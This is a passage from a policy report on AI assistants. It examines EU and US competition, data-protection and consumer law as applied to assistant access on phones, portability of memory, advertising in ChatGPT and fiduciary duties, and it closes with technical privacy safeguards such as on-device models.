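Google's argument also overlooks that its own assistant, Gemini, already has these functions, and that Google earns most of its money from advertising. Keeping rivals out would protect Nora from a careless newcomer but would not limit what Google learns about her. Tech Policy Press' *Google and Apple's Anti-DMA Lobbying Strategy Goes All-In on Security and Privacy* notes that Apple, Google's main rival in phone software, called the draft "a privacy and security disaster", and argues that security language serves to protect closed platforms. The risks are still real, whatever the companies' motives. Certification by bodies that Google did not approve, with Gemini held to the same criteria, would address them without giving Google an advantage.

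Google has appealed to the EU's General Court against the Android decision and a related order to share search data, as Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reported in late September. An appeal does not by itself suspend a decision, so the deadlines still apply.

### Whether an assistant can be a gatekeeper

The Commission can give Google these instructions because it designated Android in 2023. Its April report on the DMA, *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), lists 23 designated services from seven gatekeepers, and none is an AI assistant.

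The DMA has a category called "virtual assistant", for software that handles requests by giving access to other services or controlling devices. ChatGPT fits this description better now that it has connectors than it did when it only answered questions. The law firm Hogan Lovells makes a similar distinction between chatbots and virtual assistants, and adds that the DMA does not clearly classify agents that keep working on their own.

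The European Commission's *DMA Review* concluded that the Digital Markets Act (DMA) needed no amendment. It explains that existing duties already apply to AI that forms part of a designated service. That presumably includes the AI answers in Google Search, but it excludes ChatGPT, because OpenAI has no designated services. The Commission promised to assess whether some AI services should be designated as virtual assistants.

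The usual test for a service is 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU, along with a minimum size for the company. ChatGPT's search feature alone has about three and a half times the required number of monthly users. Whether ChatGPT has enough business users is harder to judge, because for a virtual assistant that number depends on how many developers make their software available through the assistant.

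*AI assistants face EU review for possible 'gatekeeper' designation* (Crofts, 2026) reported in June that large technology companies were telling the European Commission how many people use their assistants. Those figures are not public. By early December the Commission had announced no designation of an assistant. The Commission has 45 working days to decide after a company formally notifies it that a service meets the thresholds, and the company then has six months to comply, according to *Commission receives notifications from Apple under the Digital Markets Act* (European Commission, 2025). A company designated in January 2027 would therefore have until July to comply, shortly before the Android deadline.

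Designation would affect more than phones, because Article 6(7) also applies to functions that a company controls through a designated virtual assistant. If OpenAI sold travel bookings inside ChatGPT, for instance, it might have to give rival travel services the same access as its own. Designation could also limit bundling, because the DMA stops gatekeepers from making people sign up for one service in order to use another. Tech Policy Press' *Will the EU Designate AI Under the Digital Markets Act?* explains that this rule applies only when both services are designated. It may therefore not yet cover Google's practice of building Gemini into its search engine, which has about 90% of the world market.

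### Apple, Google and the missing Siri

Apple controls access to iPhone users but buys much of the technology behind its assistant. Scott Morton summarises press reports that Apple pays Google about $1 billion a year for a custom version of Gemini with around a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Total payments could reach $5 billion over several years.

We can infer little about which company has more bargaining power from Apple's $1 billion payment to Google, because Google pays Apple more than 20 times as much for search. Google could return the whole $1 billion by raising its search payment by 5%. Scott Morton therefore wants a separate investigation into whether the partnership closes the iPhone to other AI companies, though she acknowledges that outsiders know few of its terms. The Siri app also lets users switch to ChatGPT, so the iPhone would be closed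 to rivals only if Apple had agreed to favour Gemini or had reserved important functions for Siri.

Apple is also a gatekeeper, so the second possibility falls under Article 6(7) regardless of who supplies the model. In June 2026 Apple announced that it would delay the new Siri on iPhones and iPads in the EU and blamed the DMA. According to MLex (2026), a Commission official replied that Apple "effectively wanted a regulatory holiday" and that this would have shut out rivals trying to put their agents on the iPhone.

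Scott Morton gives little weight to the delay, which is a drawback of regulation. She expects Apple to give way because it will not want to lose European customers to Android phones with a choice of assistants. That is plausible, but those phones won't offer the full choice until August 2027. Until Apple or the Commission gives way, European iPhone owners won't get the new Siri, and rival assistants won't get the access the Commission wants for them.

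### Rival chatbots in WhatsApp

An assistant can also reach people through a messaging app. Until January 2026, WhatsApp users could chat with ChatGPT, Perplexity or smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke, which connected through WhatsApp's interface for businesses. In October 2025 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, changed the terms to exclude general-purpose assistants starting on 15 January. After that date, Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, was the only one left.

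The Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025. In March 2026 Meta offered to readmit rivals to WhatsApp for a fee. The Commission judged the fee high enough to have the same effect as the ban, and on 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends or, at the latest, June 2029. Teresa Ribera, who heads EU competition policy, said that without the order the market could have tipped before the investigation finished, and noted that half of the complainants were American companies (*Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, 2026).

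Meta replied that the Commission was letting "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free (Chan 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta has a point about OpenAI, which reached its audience mainly through its own app and website and would probably survive without WhatsApp. A small assistant that people know mainly as a WhatsApp contact is in a much weaker position. In its published decision, the Commission also rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressure justified excluding them (MLex, *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*).

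The Commission has found only that Meta appears to have broken the law, which is enough for a temporary order. Meta appealed in August to the General Court, which has suspended such an order before. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants?* cites the Commission's 2001 interim measures against the data company IMS Health.

### Amazon and Perplexity's shopping agent

A shop may refuse to deal with an assistant even if the assistant has every permission on the user's phone. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity in California over Comet, a web browser with an agent that can log in to customers' Amazon accounts and buy things for them. Amazon alleged that Comet disguised its automated visits as ordinary browsing and put customers' accounts at risk. Perplexity replied that an agent acting on a user's instructions should have the same rights as the user.

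In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet agent out of Amazon's password-protected pages. She found that Comet probably had the customers' permission but not Amazon's, and that the law required Amazon's permission. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month.

Amazon's security concern is reasonable, but the company also has commercial reasons to object. It runs its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and sells advertising in its search results. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable product will bypass sponsored listings. If shops can refuse outside agents, the largest ones can keep the role of personal assistant for themselves, at least on their own sites.

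The same dispute could arise on European phones. The Android decision lets rivals use stored data and app actions only if both the app and the user agree. For screen automation, the Commission's description mentions only the user's consent. An assistant might therefore operate the app of a shop that had refused to work with it, and the shop could go to court, as Amazon did.

### Moving an assistant's memory

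Nora's history with an assistant could also keep her with one operator, but some of it can be moved. ChatGPT users can download their past chats as a file, and Gemini accepts such files from other services. Google and Anthropic also offer a quicker way to move memories. The user pastes a prompt from the new assistant into her old one, which lists what it remembers about her, and she copies that list into the new assistant.

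This method depends on the old assistant listing everything it has stored about the user, but in the *FORGETMENOT* tests ChatGPT kept about twice as many facts as it showed on its memory page. If an exported list were no fuller than that page, and every fact were equally useful, Nora could move about half of the facts ChatGPT had stored about her. In the lock-in model, where her assistant's memory was worth 8 a month to her, she would lose 4 a month at first.

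Nora could recover some of this by also downloading her full chats, but the new assistant would have to process them and might infer different things. She would still have to set up her connectors and tasks again, and the new assistant would have no record of which of her corrections the old one had learned from.

Moving to another assistant loosens the first operator's hold on Nora, but it also leaves a copy of her data behind. Unless she deletes her old account, two operators will hold the history of her resignation, and the deletion tests on ChatGPT and Copilot suggest that some of it might persist even if she does.

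European law makes some of this data easier to move than the rest. Under general data protection law, people can obtain a copy of the data they provided to a company, but regulators' guidance excludes what the company inferred from it. Gatekeepers have a wider duty, which covers data generated by using a service and allows continuous transfer to another company. According to the Commission's review, more than 40 companies have built on these transfer tools, and users can already send their Google search history elsewhere. OpenAI is not a gatekeeper, so the wider duty doesn't apply to ChatGPT. A European user can therefore have her searches sent continuously to a new assistant but has to move her ChatGPT memories by hand.

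### Evidence on switching

People do switch assistants when they have a strong reason. In late February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply the US Defense Department after Anthropic had refused the department's terms. The next day, Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as the day before, according to Sensor Tower, which tracks app use. Anthropic's Claude rose to first place in Apple's US App Store.

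This shows that users can leave, but not that leaving is common. Daily uninstalls are normally a tiny share of an app's users, and ChatGPT's audience continued to grow. Some people who deleted the app may have kept using the website.

Other figures suggest that most people stick to one assistant. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, reported in December 2025 that fewer than one in ten weekly ChatGPT users also visited another leading assistant. This could reflect lock-in, but it could equally reflect satisfaction or little interest in comparing chatbots. To test this, researchers could pay people to switch assistants for a month and, for a random half, transfer what the old assistant had stored about them. If the people without a transfer demanded much more money to switch, or went back to their old assistant much more often, memory would be the likely reason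 people stay.

### Will assistants go the way of search?

Scott Morton argues that Google is repeating the strategy that won it the search market. Most people carry one phone, so whoever controls its operating system controls the main route to them. More users give a company more revenue and more interactions to learn from, so its product improves and attracts still more users. Rivals cut off from users fall behind, and eventually the market *tips*, meaning one company's lead becomes self-sustaining. American and European authorities spent more than a decade trying to fix this in search, largely without success. She concludes that regulators should keep access to users open before an assistant becomes dominant.

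Judge Mehta was more hopeful about competition when he decided the search remedies in 2025. He wrote that AI companies were better placed to compete with Google than any traditional search company had been in decades, and he declined to make Google sell Chrome. User figures support his view, since ChatGPT overtook the assistants of companies that already controlled phones, browsers and messaging apps, while no search engine managed to overtake Google.

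Scott Morton accepts that competition is vigorous today, perhaps more so than in the early years of search. But she says Google also faced serious rivals, such as Yahoo and Microsoft's Bing, when it began signing exclusive contracts. Those rivals did not stop the search market from tipping, so OpenAI and Anthropic may not stop the AI market from tipping either.

The disagreement depends largely on what people will use assistants for. ChatGPT attracted its users by answering questions, which requires only a text box. An assistant that reads the screen, listens for its name and acts across apps needs permissions that the owner of the operating system controls. ChatGPT's success is therefore a good guide to the future if people mostly want answers, but a weaker one if they come to rely on assistants for errands.

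It is also unclear how much assistants improve by having more users. In search, the court found that rivals lacked enough queries to improve. For AI, Scott Morton says only that Google "may learn from user interactions". The Commission has nonetheless acted on both concerns. From January 2027, Google must share anonymised search data with eligible competitors, including AI chatbots that offer search.

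Scott Morton supported the Android measures provided the Commission finalised and enforced them as drafted. She also predicted that guaranteed access to phones would attract AI founders and investors to Europe. Founders may find the final version less reassuring, since they will need certificates for the most valuable functions and some of the criteria give Google discretion.

The decision will at least produce better evidence, because after August 2027 Android users in the EU will have much freer access to rival assistants than those in the United States. If rivals gain users on European Android phones but not on American ones, system permissions were holding them back. If the two markets develop similarly, quality, habit or accumulated memory probably matters more. The comparison will be imperfect because Google could give American users some of the same functions, and people in the two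 markets may want different things from an assistant.

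## Laws and cases that limit the use of assistant data

Opening European phones to rival assistants would give Nora more operators to choose from, but it would not stop them from using her mail and chats to select ads. Other laws deal with that, and how well they protect her depends on where she lives and on whether the operator shares her data, uses it itself or lets advertisers influence its answers.

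### Purpose and consent in Europe

If Nora lives in Lyon and uses ChatGPT's Free plan, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires OpenAI to have a legal basis, such as consent, for each use of her personal data. It also requires *purpose limitation*, which means that OpenAI must collect data for stated purposes and not later use it in ways that conflict with them. To reuse her data without consent, OpenAI has to consider how closely the new purpose relates to the old one, what she would have expected, how sensitive the data is and how the reuse could affect her.

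In the spring Nora asked ChatGPT how to resign. Using that chat to choose ads for her is a different purpose, and one she had little reason to expect. According to PPC Land (2026), OpenAI emailed European users on 15 August to say that ads were coming and that it was updating its privacy policy. The June version had not listed advertising among its purposes. A new policy can inform Nora of a new purpose, but it doesn't mean she has agreed to it. OpenAI therefore needs her consent before it uses the spring chats to personalise ads, and it promises in its policy to ask for it.

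Consent under the GDPR has to be a free, specific and informed choice, made by a clear action. A box ticked in advance doesn't count, so OpenAI could not copy its American arrangement, in which personalisation appears to be on by default. Consent also isn't free if refusing costs too much. In 2024, Europe's data protection authorities advised large platforms not to make people choose only between tracking and a fee, and to consider offering a free version with less intrusive ads. OpenAI offers such a version, with generic ads, so its consent request is easier to defend than the choice Meta gave Facebook users in 2023 between paying and accepting personalised ads.

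OpenAI shows the generic ads without consent, relying on its legitimate interests. This seems to be a change from June. Digiday's *ChatGPT ads land in U.K. as OpenAI outlines EU privacy rules* describes an update that month to OpenAI's EU ads policy, under which only users who had opted in would see ads, with consent as the legal basis. By 24 August, OpenAI required consent only for personalised ads. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that Meta could not rely on legitimate interests to personalise Facebook ads, because users of a free social network could not reasonably expect it. OpenAI has a better case than Meta had, because an ad based on one conversation is much less intrusive than one based on a Facebook profile.

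Even if Nora consents, OpenAI can't use all her data for advertising. In a case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, the EU Court of Justice held in 2024 that Meta could not use all the data it held about a person for advertising, without limits on the data's age or type. An operator that used every chat Nora had ever written to target ads would face the same restriction.

Nora's mail is harder to use lawfully than her chats, because she can consent only for herself. Her sister's messages contain personal data about her sister and some about their mother. If OpenAI used those messages to choose ads, it would need a legal basis that also covers the sister and mother, neither of whom has a setting to control that use.

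A private contract may protect Nora's mail better than the law does. Google's rules for outside apps that connect to Gmail forbid using the data to serve ads, which would explain why OpenAI makes that promise for Google apps in particular. But Google enforces these rules itself, and it competes with the companies that must follow them.

### Health and other sensitive data

The GDPR gives extra protection to *special categories* of data, including health, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation. To use such data, a company needs the person's explicit consent or one of a few other exceptions, which do not include legitimate interests. OpenAI therefore could not rely on legitimate interests, its usual ground for generic ads, if it chose an ad based on a chat about Nora's back. Its rule against placing ads near health conversations avoids the obvious cases.

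Less obvious cases of special-category data are common in an intent stream. In 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that data belongs to a special category if someone can deduce a sensitive fact from it, and in 2024 it treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data. By that standard, Nora's weekly physiotherapy appointment is health data. Her request for a desk chair may be too, if she mentions that she can't sit for long. Applied literally, the test would cover a large share of what people tell an assistant, because operators can use models to deduce so much from ordinary conversation.

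The Digital Services Act (DSA) goes further than the GDPR by forbidding online platforms to show ads based on profiling that uses special-category data, even if the user consents. The legal text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* applies this ban to providers of online platforms, but the European Commission has designated ChatGPT as a search engine. MLex's *OpenAI ads' use of sensitive information questioned by EU lawmaker Gozi* (2026) reports that Sandro Gozi, a member of the European Parliament, asked whether existing rules could prevent such targeting in AI services. For ChatGPT, the GDPR prevents it unless the user explicitly agrees, but the DSA's ban may not apply.

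*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) offers a way to close this gap. It argues that ChatGPT is a platform as well as a search engine, partly because users can publish custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT they have set up for a particular task. If the Commission accepted that view, the ban would probably apply to at least some of ChatGPT's ads.

Even where the ban clearly applies, outsiders have to find the violations. Agence Europe's *Nine civil society organisations urge European Commission to open a new investigation* reports that the groups complained to European and national authorities about the social network X after AI Forensics found brands and financial institutions apparently targeting ads by political opinion or sexual orientation. In ChatGPT, advertisers might never select a sensitive group, because OpenAI's system matches ads to conversations. A list of their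 targeting choices would then show nothing improper.

### Combining data inside one company

Under Article 5(2) of the Digital Markets Act, a gatekeeper may not combine personal data from a designated service with data from its other services, or use data from one in the other, unless the user has been given a specific choice and has consented. If the user refuses, the gatekeeper may ask again no more than once a year.

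Google Search, Maps and YouTube are designated services, so Google needs Nora's consent before it combines her history on them with what she tells Gemini. Gmail and Gemini are not designated, so Article 5(2) doesn't by itself cover combining data from those two. Her mailbox probably reveals more about her than her map searches, but it gets only the GDPR's protection.

In the EU, Meta would need users' consent to choose Facebook ads based on their conversations with Meta AI, which may be why it left the EU out when it began doing this elsewhere. The Commission enforced the consent rule in April 2025, when it fined Meta €200 million for making users either pay or let the company combine their data. Meta then agreed to offer a version with less personalised ads from January 2026.

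None of this limits OpenAI, which is not a gatekeeper. If the Commission designated ChatGPT as a virtual assistant, Article 5(2) would limit how OpenAI could combine ChatGPT conversations with data from other services, such as a browser or a shopping service.

### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. Until then, the category had contained only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can answer by searching the web.

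The extra duties begin four months after OpenAI received notice. The Commission says the deadline is January 2027, while *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) says it is the end of December. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks its service poses to fundamental rights, elections, minors and users' well-being. It must do so every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks (Slaughter and May, 2026). It must also pay for independent audits, give approved researchers access to data, and publish a searchable record of its ads.

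The ad record would have to show who paid for each ad and whether the advertiser aimed it at particular groups. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, wants it to include advertisers' context hints, because these would reveal whether a company had asked to show ads to people describing symptoms or family trouble. She expects OpenAI to reply that hints describe conversations, not groups of people. The Commission could settle this with guidelines. Without the hints, researchers could see that a moving company advertised in France but not that it asked to reach people about to resign.

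Very large services must also offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't depend on profiling. Olaizola Rosenblat thinks ChatGPT's memory should count as profiling, so switching memory off and using a temporary chat might satisfy the rule. But Nora may reveal her job, health and politics in one long conversation, and the assistant will use all of it in its next answer. The drafters had ranked lists in mind, and nobody has yet worked out what a conversation without profiling would look like.

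Lawyers disagree about how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, gives the example of a local election, where a request for the candidates' names would probably fall under the DSA but a conversation about whom to vote for might not. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, the legal scholar Marco Bassini notes that the user count behind the designation covers only the search feature, while the designation simply names ChatGPT.

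OpenAI must assess risks from its service and its "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could be one of those systems, which would widen coverage. Lorente and Gardhouse go further and argue that ChatGPT works as a search engine even when it answers from what the model learned in training, since people use it for the same purpose. Joan Barata, a law professor quoted by Tech Policy Press in 2025, doubted that ChatGPT fitted any of the DSA's main categories. Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, considers the Commission's choice defensible because the DSA lets a search engine present results in any format. He wrote this before the Commission published its full decision.

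A narrow reading would produce odd results for ads. ChatGPT automatically searches for some questions and not others, so if Nora asked two similar questions about her move, the DSA's stricter duties could apply to only one of them. The wording on the ad record favours wide coverage, since the duty covers ads that a very large search engine shows on its interface, and ChatGPT's ads all appear in one place.

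Breaching the EU's Digital Services Act can bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* (2026). Mast notes that missing the deadline triggers no automatic penalty. The Commission designated the shopping site Temu in May 2024 and fined it €200 million two years later, so a fine over OpenAI's ad system before 2028 would be quick by comparison.

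European data protection law has been harder to enforce against AI companies. Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 over its handling of ChatGPT users' data, but a court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*. The rules may also loosen. The privacy group noyb, which Schrems founded, opposes a leaked draft proposal by the Irish presidency of the EU's Council, and its post *AI* says the draft puts AI companies' profits ahead of people's rights.

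### Paid answers

The GDPR does little to restrict a biased hotel recommendation if the operator used Nora's data lawfully, but EU consumer law addresses it more directly. A trader must clearly disclose when someone has paid for a higher ranking in search results, including through a larger commission on each sale. An operator would probably break this rule if its assistant put hotel B first because of its higher commission without disclosing it, but could keep recommending hotel B if it disclosed the commission.

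### American law and published promises

In Pittsburgh, Nora has no equivalent of the GDPR. Her main federal protection is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A company that publishes a privacy promise therefore takes on an obligation it might not otherwise have had.

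The online therapy company BetterHelp promised to keep users' health information private but shared email addresses and other data with Facebook, Snapchat and others for advertising. In 2023 it agreed to pay $7.8 million and to stop sharing health data for ads. The FTC could enforce OpenAI's promise never to give advertisers users' chats in the same way, along with its promise that ads don't influence answers. If OpenAI let an advertiser change an answer despite that second promise, the FTC would have a straightforward deception case, provided it could prove the influence.

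A promise about data binds an operator only to what the promise says. OpenAI tells American users that it may use their past chats to choose ads, so doing that is not deceptive. An operator can also change a promise for the future. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded that OpenAI amended its US privacy policy on 11 May 2026 to mention data received from advertisers and to add ad personalisation as a purpose. OpenAI had already told users about the use of past chats in its February launch announcement, which would weaken any claim that it had hidden the practice.

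Applying a weaker promise to data collected under a stronger one is riskier. In 2004 the FTC charged Gateway Learning, the seller of the *Hooked on Phonics* reading programme, with renting out customers' details after promising not to, and with applying its revised policy to people who had signed up under the old one, and Gateway settled. If OpenAI dropped its promise about Google apps next year, it could not safely use this year's email for ads without asking users. So if an operator loosened its rules, as Hitzig forecasts, the law would slow it but would not stop it from applying the looser rules to new conversations.

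The FTC can also act when a company has made no promise, if an ad looks like something else. In 2013 it told search engines to distinguish paid results from ordinary ones, and said a voice service that reads out results should disclose the ads aloud. A paid recommendation in an assistant's answer is close to that example. But for a first violation, the FTC usually obtains an order about future conduct, sometimes with refunds, and can seek large penalties only if the company breaks the order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking a 2012 order.

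In January 2026, Senator Edward Markey wrote to OpenAI and six other companies about the risk of deceptive ads in chatbots and the use of sensitive conversations to target ads. Such letters can embarrass companies but aren't legally binding.

### What changes when Nora reaches Denver

Pennsylvania had no general consumer privacy law at the end of 2025, but it does have a strict wiretapping law. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that a shopper could use that law to sue over a tracker on a shop's website. The class action over Perplexity's trackers is one of many American suits about such tools, and these suits concern outsiders who receive a conversation. It is much harder to accuse an operator of eavesdropping when Nora knows she is talking to it, and her consent is a defence.

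If Nora moved to Colorado, she would gain the right to opt out of targeted advertising. Colorado's privacy law defines this as advertising based on a person's activity across unrelated companies' sites and apps, and excludes ads based on activity within one company's own services. She could therefore stop OpenAI from using an outside shop's records to target her, but not from using her ChatGPT history.

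Two other parts of the Colorado law might apply. A company needs consent to process sensitive data, including data that reveals a health condition, and Nora could argue that her physiotherapy appointments are sensitive. A company also needs consent to use personal data for a purpose that is not compatible with the one it originally stated, and Nora could argue that she linked her calendar to schedule interviews. She could not bring the case herself, because only the state's attorney general and district attorneys enforce the law.

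California comes closer to protecting email itself. It classes the contents of a person's email as sensitive unless the company is the intended recipient, and it lets people limit a company's use of sensitive data. Even when someone sets that limit, the company may still show ads that don't rely on a profile as part of the current interaction. The right to limit use also doesn't cover data that a company does not process to infer characteristics about a person. An operator whose ad system never records a user's traits could claim this exception.

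Most state chatbot laws address dangers other than the use of data. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to make clear that the user is talking to a machine and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Utah does restrict data use, but only for mental health chatbots. Since May 2025, the supplier of such a chatbot may not use what a person types to decide whether to show an ad, which product to advertise or how to present it, except to promote the chatbot itself. It must also label ads and may not sell users' messages. This is close to a complete ban on the supplier's own use of messages, but it covers only chatbots that present themselves as therapy or that a reasonable person would take for it, so it doesn't protect people who confide in a general assistant.

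### Stored chats as evidence

Data that an operator keeps can also reach people neither it nor the user intended. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 for training on its articles without permission, and wanted ChatGPT's records to see how often the assistant reproduced its articles. In May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered temporary chats and chats that users had deleted on the Free, Plus and Pro plans. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments to people uninvolved in the dispute, but a district judge upheld the order.

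The duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, though OpenAI had to retain what it had already saved. The court then ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper and other plaintiffs a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, but in January 2026 the district judge confirmed that it had to produce the whole sample. The judges relied on the removal of identifying details and on a protective order restricting who could see the chats. The copyright claims are still undecided.

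The data was not used for advertising, and the plaintiffs had no interest in any particular user. But the case shows that a deletion setting can't guarantee deletion. OpenAI's European policy lets it keep data beyond the 30-day deletion period where the law requires it to. Removing names also protects users only partly, as the inference experiments showed. A more ordinary risk for Nora is that her employer could sue to recover the March bonus, and its lawyers could ask her to produce the chats in which she planned to resign after collecting it.

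### What the existing rules reach

| Rule | Third-party sharing | First-party use for ads | Steering of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Needs a legal basis | Needs a legal basis, and explicit consent for sensitive data | Only through limits on the data used |
| Digital Markets Act, Article 5(2) | Consent to combine data with a third party's | Consent to combine data across a gatekeeper's services | No |
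| DSA ban on sensitive profiling | No | Yes, but only on online platforms | No |
| DSA duties of very large services | No direct limit | Public ad record and audits | Possibly, through risk assessments |
| EU consumer law | No | No | Requires disclosure of paid ranking |
| FTC rule against deception | If it breaks a promise | If it breaks a promise | If it breaks a promise or hides an ad |
| Colorado privacy law | Opt-out from sale and targeted ads | Consent for sensitive data and incompatible purposes | No |
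| Utah mental health chatbot law | Bans sale of users' messages | Bans using messages to choose ads | Requires labels |

Steering is the least regulated of the three, and the rules that cover it mostly require disclosure. In the book experiment, labels had no clear effect on what people chose.

### A duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars would restrict the operator's conduct even when it has disclosed everything. In 2016 Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed treating some online companies as *information fiduciaries*. A fiduciary is someone, such as a lawyer or doctor, whom the law requires to act in another person's interest. Patients tell doctors things they tell no one else and can't easily judge the advice they get back, so a doctor may not exploit those confidences. Balkin thinks online companies are in a similar position but owe narrower duties, because people don't expect a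 search engine to look after them as a doctor would. Under his proposal, the companies could still earn money from data but could not win people's trust and then use what they learned to work against them.

Balkin also uses the analogy to argue that limits on online companies' use of personal data would survive a free speech challenge, since American courts have long accepted similar limits on lawyers and doctors. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law restricting the use of pharmacy records in drug marketing, ruling that the law burdened speech.

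In 2021, Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed a broader version that would forbid companies to process data or design products in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust them. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief from August 2026, applies the idea to AI. It fits assistants better than social networks because Nora gives her assistant errands and authority over her accounts, and human agents who accept that kind of authority already owe loyalty to the people they act for.

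The first difficulty is defining what loyalty requires. Suppose the assistant recommends hotel B, and its operator gives Nora enough of the commission to leave her slightly better off than at hotel A. A rule against any conflict of interest would prohibit this because the operator kept the rest, but a rule based only on her benefit would allow it. If the operator kept the whole commission and told her so, it would satisfy a disclosure rule even though she got the worse deal. People also have conflicting interests, and Nora may not know whether she cares more about her salary or about living near her mother.

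Supporters reply that courts have long decided case by case what the general duty means for trustees and investment advisers. American investment advisers may even keep some conflicts of interest if they explain them and the client agrees. This is a fair reply, but advisers' clients sign up for advice about one thing, while an assistant may advise on anything. A narrower duty would be easier to apply because it would cover only whether somebody else's money had changed the advice to Nora, not whether the advice was best for her. Auditors could check compliance by comparing answers with a campaign switched on and off, as described earlier.

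In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen argued in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* that the interests of a company that depends on targeted ads constantly differ from its users', so a real duty of loyalty would forbid the business and a weak one would change little. They also pointed out that directors owe duties to shareholders, and worried that the fiduciary label would make dominant companies look respectable and distract from breaking up their power. Balkin's answer on shareholders is convincing, since directors have to obey the law even when it costs their shareholders money. His supporters have to choose which ads a loyal company could show.

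An ad shown below the answer seems compatible with loyalty if it is based only on the current chat and doesn't affect the advice. An ad based on what she confided in past chats is more doubtful. In the hypothetical auction between the moving company and the storage firm, OpenAI would lose a quarter of its income per ad shown if it stopped using past chats. That loss would hurt an ad-funded service but wouldn't close it. Khan and Pozen's objection is much stronger against an operator that earns commissions on what its assistant recommends.

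A fixed rule for the most sensitive uses would avoid much of the argument over definitions. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, from the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, discusses AI companions, where advertising rewards operators for encouraging emotional dependence and drawing out intimate details. One proposal for the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act would restrict ads on AI products that people use for emotional support or therapy. Regulators could enforce that restriction more easily than a general duty of loyalty, but Nora's job search, savings and move to Denver would still fall under existing rules.

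## Tests of technical limits

A law can forbid an operator from using Nora's email to choose ads, but regulators still have to detect violations. A technical safeguard would prevent the misuse, or at least leave evidence of it. Whether it helps Nora depends on whom it keeps out. She might want to hide her resignation from advertisers, other companies such as trackers, staff at the company that owns the servers, or the operator's own ad system.

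| Safeguard | Advertisers and other companies | Staff at the company that owns the servers | The operator's own ad system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encryption | Keeps out eavesdroppers only | No | No |
| The operator's model on the user's device | Yes, for data that stays there | Yes, for data that stays there | Only if the software on the device doesn't pick ads or report back |
| An open-weight model that the user runs | Yes, until it contacts a service | Yes on her own computer, no on an ordinary rented server | Yes, because there is no operator |
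| Confidential computing | Yes, unless the approved software sends them data | Yes, apart from flaws | Only if the approved software doesn't pick ads itself |
| PromptPET, which rewrites prompts | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| GAAP, which asks before disclosing data | Yes, unless the user agrees | No, for data she lets a cloud model read | No, for data she lets a cloud model read |

PromptPET and GAAP are research systems, while companies already offer the others. Ordinary encryption, included in the table for comparison, protects data in storage and crossing the network, but the server has to decrypt a prompt before a model can process it (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*).

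### Models on the user's own device

In *on-device processing*, the model runs on the user's phone or laptop. If Nora's phone finds the recruiter's deadline by itself, the operator receives nothing to store, train on or use for ads. Researchers can partly check this by recording the phone's network traffic.

The operator still writes the software. It could have the phone choose an ad from a downloaded list, based on Nora's messages, and report only which ad appeared. Her messages would then determine her ads without leaving the phone. In October 2026 Google announced AISeal, which protects the personal data that on-device AI uses even if an attacker takes over the rest of the Android system, according to ケータイ Watch's *グーグル、Android新AI保護「AISeal」発表 OS乗っ取り時もデータ保護* (2026). AISeal defends against attackers and would not stop Google's own software from choosing ads.

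The way companies divide work between devices and servers also suggests that small models can't yet do everything cloud assistants do. Apple runs some of its new models on the device but sends the most demanding tasks, including complex reasoning and tool use, to servers. Google gives a similar reason for running its largest models in the cloud. The errands that reveal the most about Nora, such as comparing apartments against her bank balance and her sister's emails, are the kind that tend to need a server.

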